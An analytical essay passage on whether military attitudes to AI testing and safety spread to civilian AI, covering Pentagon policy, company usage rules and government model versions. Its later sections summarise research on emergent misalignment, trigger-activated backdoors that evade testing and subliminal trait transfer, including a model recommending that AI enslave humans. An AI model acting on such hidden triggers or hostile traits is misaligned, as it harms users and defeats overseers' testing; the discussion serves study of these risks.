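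The sentence compares two risks without estimating either. Suppose that another month of testing has a probability *p* of revealing a fault that would do harm *H*, and that the delay would do harm *D*. Skipping the month makes sense only if *D* is greater than *p* × *H*. In a war, *D* can include soldiers who die for lack of a better system, and *H* can include soldiers and civilians killed by a faulty one, so the memo could be right about some military uses and wrong about others. For an office that pays housing benefit, *D* might be one more month with the old software, so even if the memo is right about a military system, it doesn't follow that the office should skip the testing.

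According to Toh and Ayoub, Hegseth had already halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons and ended all its contractor support. The office oversees 268 systems, some of which make extensive use of AI. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, removed its guidelines on responsible AI from its website. The guidelines had been hard to enforce. In a 2022 review, the unit found that contractors often left out basic details of how their algorithms worked.

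Some of the loosening predates this administration. The 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required tests to "ensure" that a weapon would minimise unintended attacks, while the 2023 version requires only that they "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The newer wording may be more realistic, since no amount of testing can rule out every failure. But the 2023 version doesn't define "sufficient", so an official in a hurry can more easily approve a weapon.

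The memo said that competition between small teams drove America's commercial AI leadership and that "we must bring this model into the Department". On this account, speed was a civilian norm that the Pentagon was importing, not a military tradition.

### Why military laxity might not survive the move

*Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) explains why armed forces might tolerate unreliable AI for longer than companies do. A company that rushes out a bad product can lose customers or a lawsuit, and outsiders often discover its mistakes. A judge may notice, for example, that a chatbot invented a legal precedent. An army has no customers to lose, taxpayers cover its failed projects, and secrecy hides many of its errors. Even the army may not know its error rate, because it often cannot find out who was in a building it bombed. Sullivan teaches law at West Point but writes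 in a personal capacity.

He overstates the contrast somewhat, because armed forces do get feedback when a failure hurts their own side. Toh and Ayoub describe a Navy exercise off California in which drone boats were so hard to coordinate that the Navy halted operations to review safety. After this and some drone crashes in other tests, Anduril, which had supplied the boats' autonomy software, acknowledged that it was important to catch problems in controlled settings. Most soldiers who tried an augmented-reality headset reported at least one physical impairment, and the Army still has no effective version. But foreign civilians are much less likely to be heard when a targeting system makes a mistake.

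Sullivan's main concern is that civilian rules may not work for armies, but his argument also applies to migration from military to civilian systems. If armies tolerate unreliable AI because they lack customers, lawsuits and outside scrutiny, that tolerance should weaken when a system reaches a business that faces all three. It could survive in an agency such as ICE, because people facing deportation can't choose another agency, suing ICE is difficult, and ICE has published no error rate for ELITE. The Department of Homeland Security freed ELITE from federal risk-management requirements, but it did so under civilian rules, and there is no sign that it was following the Pentagon's example.

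### Military influence or commercial racing

If the Pentagon's attitude spreads to its suppliers, their safety policies are a likely place for it to appear. OpenAI, which has agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, first published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Under the revised version, OpenAI may release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

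The written framework of one of the Pentagon's main suppliers puts safeguards ahead of speed. But both versions predate the Pentagon's memo, so they can't show how the company has responded to it.

AI developers also have a commercial reason to be careful. Companies that let an AI agent use their email and bank accounts don't want one that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The developer of a badly behaved model could therefore lose customers, which is the market feedback Sullivan describes.

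The companies have loosened some of their commitments, but this fits commercial competition better than military influence. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, nine months before the Pentagon's memo, it said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it changed its policy in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead.

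Military pressure seems unlikely to explain Anthropic's new policy, even though the company published it in the same week that Hegseth was threatening the company. The Pentagon was demanding changes to Anthropic's usage policy, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. It would be odd for the company to resist that demand and give way on one that nobody is known to have made. A policy of this kind also takes months to write, so the work probably began before the ultimatum.

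The two kinds of pressure cannot always be separated. Companies cite competition with China to argue for government support or lighter regulation, and the Pentagon cites it to argue for speed, so each can strengthen the other's case. The evidence of military influence would be stronger if a company had relaxed a safety requirement for a defence customer and then for everyone else, or if a civilian regulator had cited a military AI standard when it lowered its own, but the public record of these cases shows neither.

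## Military and civilian versions of the same language model

If a company relaxes a language model's restrictions for a defence customer, the change could also reach its civilian users, because both groups may be using the same weights. In the earlier cases, people, equipment or contract terms had to move from one sector to the other, but a developer can supply the same language model to an army and the public at the same time.

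### How armed forces get language models

The simplest way to serve a government customer is to supply the ordinary model under different terms. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to write contracts that tailor its restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. For example, selected agencies may use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, this includes combating human trafficking and detecting covert influence campaigns.

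A developer can also tune a separate version by giving a finished model extra training that adjusts its weights. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that work in classified environments. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists several differences from ordinary Claude. Most are capabilities, such as a better grasp of intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain languages and dialects, but the models also refuse less often when they handle classified information. Ordinary Claude might decline to summarise a document marked secret because it looks like a leak, but an analyst with a clearance doesn't need that caution. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but gives no figures for how much less often it refuses.

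The Pentagon also offers commercial models through its own portal, GenAI.mil, which it launched on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could all use it immediately for tasks such as research and writing documents (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The portal handles sensitive but unclassified information. It passed one million users within two months (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). By September 2026, more than two million people were using it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of the three million people eligible.

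ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. One defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for working with text (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but a dispute with Anthropic prevented it. Claude was still missing in late August, a week after a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic illegal, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

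Much of what people do on GenAI.mil is ordinary office work. Examples in Google Cloud's announcement (2025) include summarising policy handbooks and drawing up compliance checklists, which a bank might do with the same model. A soldier who uses Gemini this way creates no military capability or norm that could later migrate.

### What the companies say they change

Google's chief executive said in that announcement that Pentagon staff would get the same AI "that businesses use every day". OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom version of ChatGPT, but mainly discusses where the system runs, how it protects data and which office tasks it supports. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* likewise lists only ordinary features of Grok for Government, such as adjustable reasoning and customisable workspaces.

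Agreements for classified work go further. OpenAI published part of its contract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), while the main account of Google's comes from The Information, as relayed by Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The three companies have combined training, filters and contract terms in different ways:

| | Training | Filters and other safety settings | Contract terms |
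|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Gov) | Refuses less when handling classified material | No difference described | Exceptions for selected agencies |
| OpenAI (agreement of February 2026) | No models without safety training | OpenAI runs and updates them | All lawful purposes, with stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Google (agreement of April 2026) | No difference described | Google reportedly adjusts them at the government's request | All lawful uses |

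OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud and does not install them on equipment such as drones, partly so that it can check how the Pentagon uses them. It said that other AI companies had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI did not name those companies, and it had an interest in the comparison because it was defending an unpopular contract.

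Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Google could not veto particular uses under its agreement. A Google spokesperson said the company still believed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

Google may have given the Pentagon more freedom than Anthropic did, but Google's method is less likely to affect civilians. A developer can loosen a filter for one customer and leave it in place for everyone else. Retraining changes the model's weights, and a developer could later build a civilian product from those weights or from text the retrained model generated. Outsiders cannot check any of this because they have no access to models on classified networks.

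### Whether terms changed for ordinary customers

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company had removed the military prohibition without announcing it, but still forbade customers to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted to make its rules clearer and pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA. OpenAI's public list of policy changes mentions only greater clarity and some additional guidance.

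By the company's account, demand from the national security sector was part of the reason it removed the ban. The same policy covered everyone, so the ban ended for ordinary customers too. The practical effect on them was probably small. A transport firm could now use ChatGPT to plan deliveries to an army base without worrying about the policy, but using it to design a bomb was still not allowed. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the change was significant because the new wording emphasized legality more than safety.

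OpenAI has since begun treating government customers differently from others. An October copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) bans developing, procuring or using weapons, explicitly including conventional ones. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, keeps that ban. It also requires OpenAI's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use, and lets the company exempt approved partners from some restrictions. OpenAI therefore no longer has to loosen the rules for everyone to win a military contract.

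Google published a set of AI principles in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The company promised not to build weapons or certain surveillance systems. The pledge, reproduced in Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*, also covered other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Google deleted the pledge on 4 February 2025. In Google's *Responsible AI*, two executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security.

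The deleted pledge limited what Google itself would build. The rules for Gemini users are in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, seven weeks before Google dropped the pledge. Those rules still forbid users to incite violence or track people without consent. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a revision that simplified the wording without adding rules or changing enforcement. Military demand may well have influenced Google's principles, but there is no sign that it changed the terms for ordinary users.

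### A Pentagon phrase in rules for the police

The best candidate for a military norm in these documents is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI uses similar wording in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which cover law enforcement as well as armed forces. It refuses to support systems that limit users' ability to exercise "appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

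OpenAI's principles resemble the directive in substance as well as wording. Neither requires a person to decide on each action if people have already made informed decisions about what type of target the system may engage, where and for how long. The principles do not rule out using OpenAI's models in targeting, but they call for closer scrutiny of such systems.

The directive came first, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cites it by number and date, so the company knew the text. But it might have taken the idea from the wider debate about autonomous weapons, where similar phrases are common. The principles are stricter about arrests, forbidding a system to determine automatically that someone meets the legal standard for arrest or detention. A military definition of human control has probably entered a civilian company's rules for the police, but it has had no known effect yet on how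 police use force.

### How training can spread beyond its purpose

Unlike visible rules and contracts, a norm in a model's weights could spread without anyone intending it. For example, a developer might train a military version to be less cautious, then train its next civilian model on text that version wrote, which could make the civilian model less cautious too. Google and OpenAI both promise not to train their public models on data from GenAI.mil. This rules out the most direct way for data from that portal to reach them, but the promises may not cover training examples that a developer writes itself when it prepares a government version.

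Training a language model for one purpose can also change its behavior in unrelated areas. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for instance recommending that AI enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, so the 20 percent figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

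In the same study, training on the same flawed code produced almost no hostile answers when the user in the examples explained that the code was for a security class. The hostility therefore seems to have come from the apparent intention to harm the user, rather than from the skill of writing bad code. The researchers also tested models that others had trained to comply with harmful requests. These models refused much less but rarely gave hostile answers to the open questions. Claude Gov's training, as Anthropic describes it, is closer to these two comparisons than to the main experiment, since an analyst with a clearance has a legitimate reason to ask about secret documents. That makes a broad change in character less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

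Ordinary testing might also miss such a change. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular trigger. The model then gave hostile answers when the trigger was present but otherwise seemed normal. A developer would have to test a government version under conditions like those of its classified work to find a problem that appears only there.

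### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a trait to another through data that has no visible connection with it. They instructed a version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

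They repeated the experiment with a model that had become hostile through training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Copies trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to open questions close to 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for copies trained on numbers from a normal model.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and training shifts the first model's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, the first model's output then differs from the second's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix that describes how the output changes as the weights change. If the second model takes a small training step to imitate that output, its weights move by a multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see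 whether this step points the same way as the original shift, multiply the two together:

Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the second model never moves away from the first model's change, whatever the input was about. If the two models start with different weights, their matrices differ and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers only one small step, so the experiments are better evidence for ordinary training.

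A government version of Claude would presumably share starting weights with the civilian model Anthropic made it from. If Anthropic trained another copy of that civilian model on the government version's output, the copy could pick up a trait even if staff had removed every mention of military matters. A new generation of models that starts from fresh weights would be much less prone to this hidden transfer, but it could still learn from anything openly present in the text, such as a readiness to answer questions that the older civilian model refused.

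### Why a military trait might stay narrow

Developers often struggle to make a trait carry over from one setting to another. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a company cannot easily make honesty carry over, a habit of handling secret documents may not carry over either.

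Kutasov and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, reported more mixed results in *Teaching Claude Why*. When they trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas, the models improved on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked far better and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about how Claude should act, and why, also helped.

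These findings are compatible with those of Betley and colleagues. In both studies, how far the effects of training spread seems to have depended on whether the examples implied a general reason for the behaviour. A government version trained on thousands of examples of answering because the user has a clearance might learn a narrow rule about clearances, while one trained on examples that present caution as an obstacle could learn something broader.

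None of these four studies tested a model tuned for armed forces, and neither Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov nor OpenAI's accounts of its Pentagon work report a test of how such a model affects a civilian one. Researchers could run that test by tuning one copy of a model for military work and another on the same amount of unrelated material. Both copies would write ordinary text, such as summaries of news articles, and each set of text would be used to train a separate civilian copy. If the civilian copy trained on the military version's text refused fewer harmful requests than the other, the effect of the military tuning would have passed through that text. Until someone runs this experiment with realistic military training, transfer by this route remains a technical possibility.

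### Civilian data in military targeting

There is better evidence of movement in the other direction, from civilian data to military use. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that policymakers worry too much about whether AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. They think surveillance and the selection of targets deserve more attention, because armed forces already use AI for both. Their argument runs as follows:

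1. Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of text and images that include personal information about civilians.
2. Data that helps a company aim advertisements can also help an army identify and locate people.
3. Nobody has a reliable way to remove personal information from a trained model or to stop outsiders from extracting it.
4. Commercial models therefore connect civilians' personal data to military surveillance and lists of targets, including those of hostile states.

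For the third step, they cite attacks that recover training data from a model's answers without access to its weights, so keeping the weights secret would not prevent them. Trying to remove a person's data from a trained model can even backfire, because an attacker who compares the model before and after may be able to reconstruct the deleted data.

The fourth step is less certain. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Lavender and similar Israeli systems as a warning, but acknowledge that these are not the kind of general-purpose models they want to restrict. Their examples of commercial models in targeting are mostly sales pitches, such as a proposal to use OpenAI's image generator to help the Pentagon's computers recognise things on a battlefield. An army trying to find someone would usually learn more from phone records or a data broker than from the personal data a language model has memorised.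 The greater danger may be that AI can combine such records, a concern Anthropic raised about surveillance. Removing personal data from a model's training would do little to stop AI from combining them.

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI and personal data from commercial models. They want developers to exclude personal information from training data, and armed forces to trace the data and labour behind any model they use. They also want governments to study whether military models built without commercial sources would be more accurate and secure. They concede that separate models would still make mistakes and be open to attacks that extract their data.

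Governments have since moved the other way. GenAI.mil depends entirely on commercial suppliers. Google and OpenAI promise to keep the Pentagon's data out of their civilian models, but the Gemini and ChatGPT models they supply still carry over their training on civilian data. An army that wanted complete separation would have to pay for its own model and would probably get a weaker one, since companies now fund most AI research. It would also have to do its own safety training, which it currently gets from suppliers that have civilian customers to satisfy.
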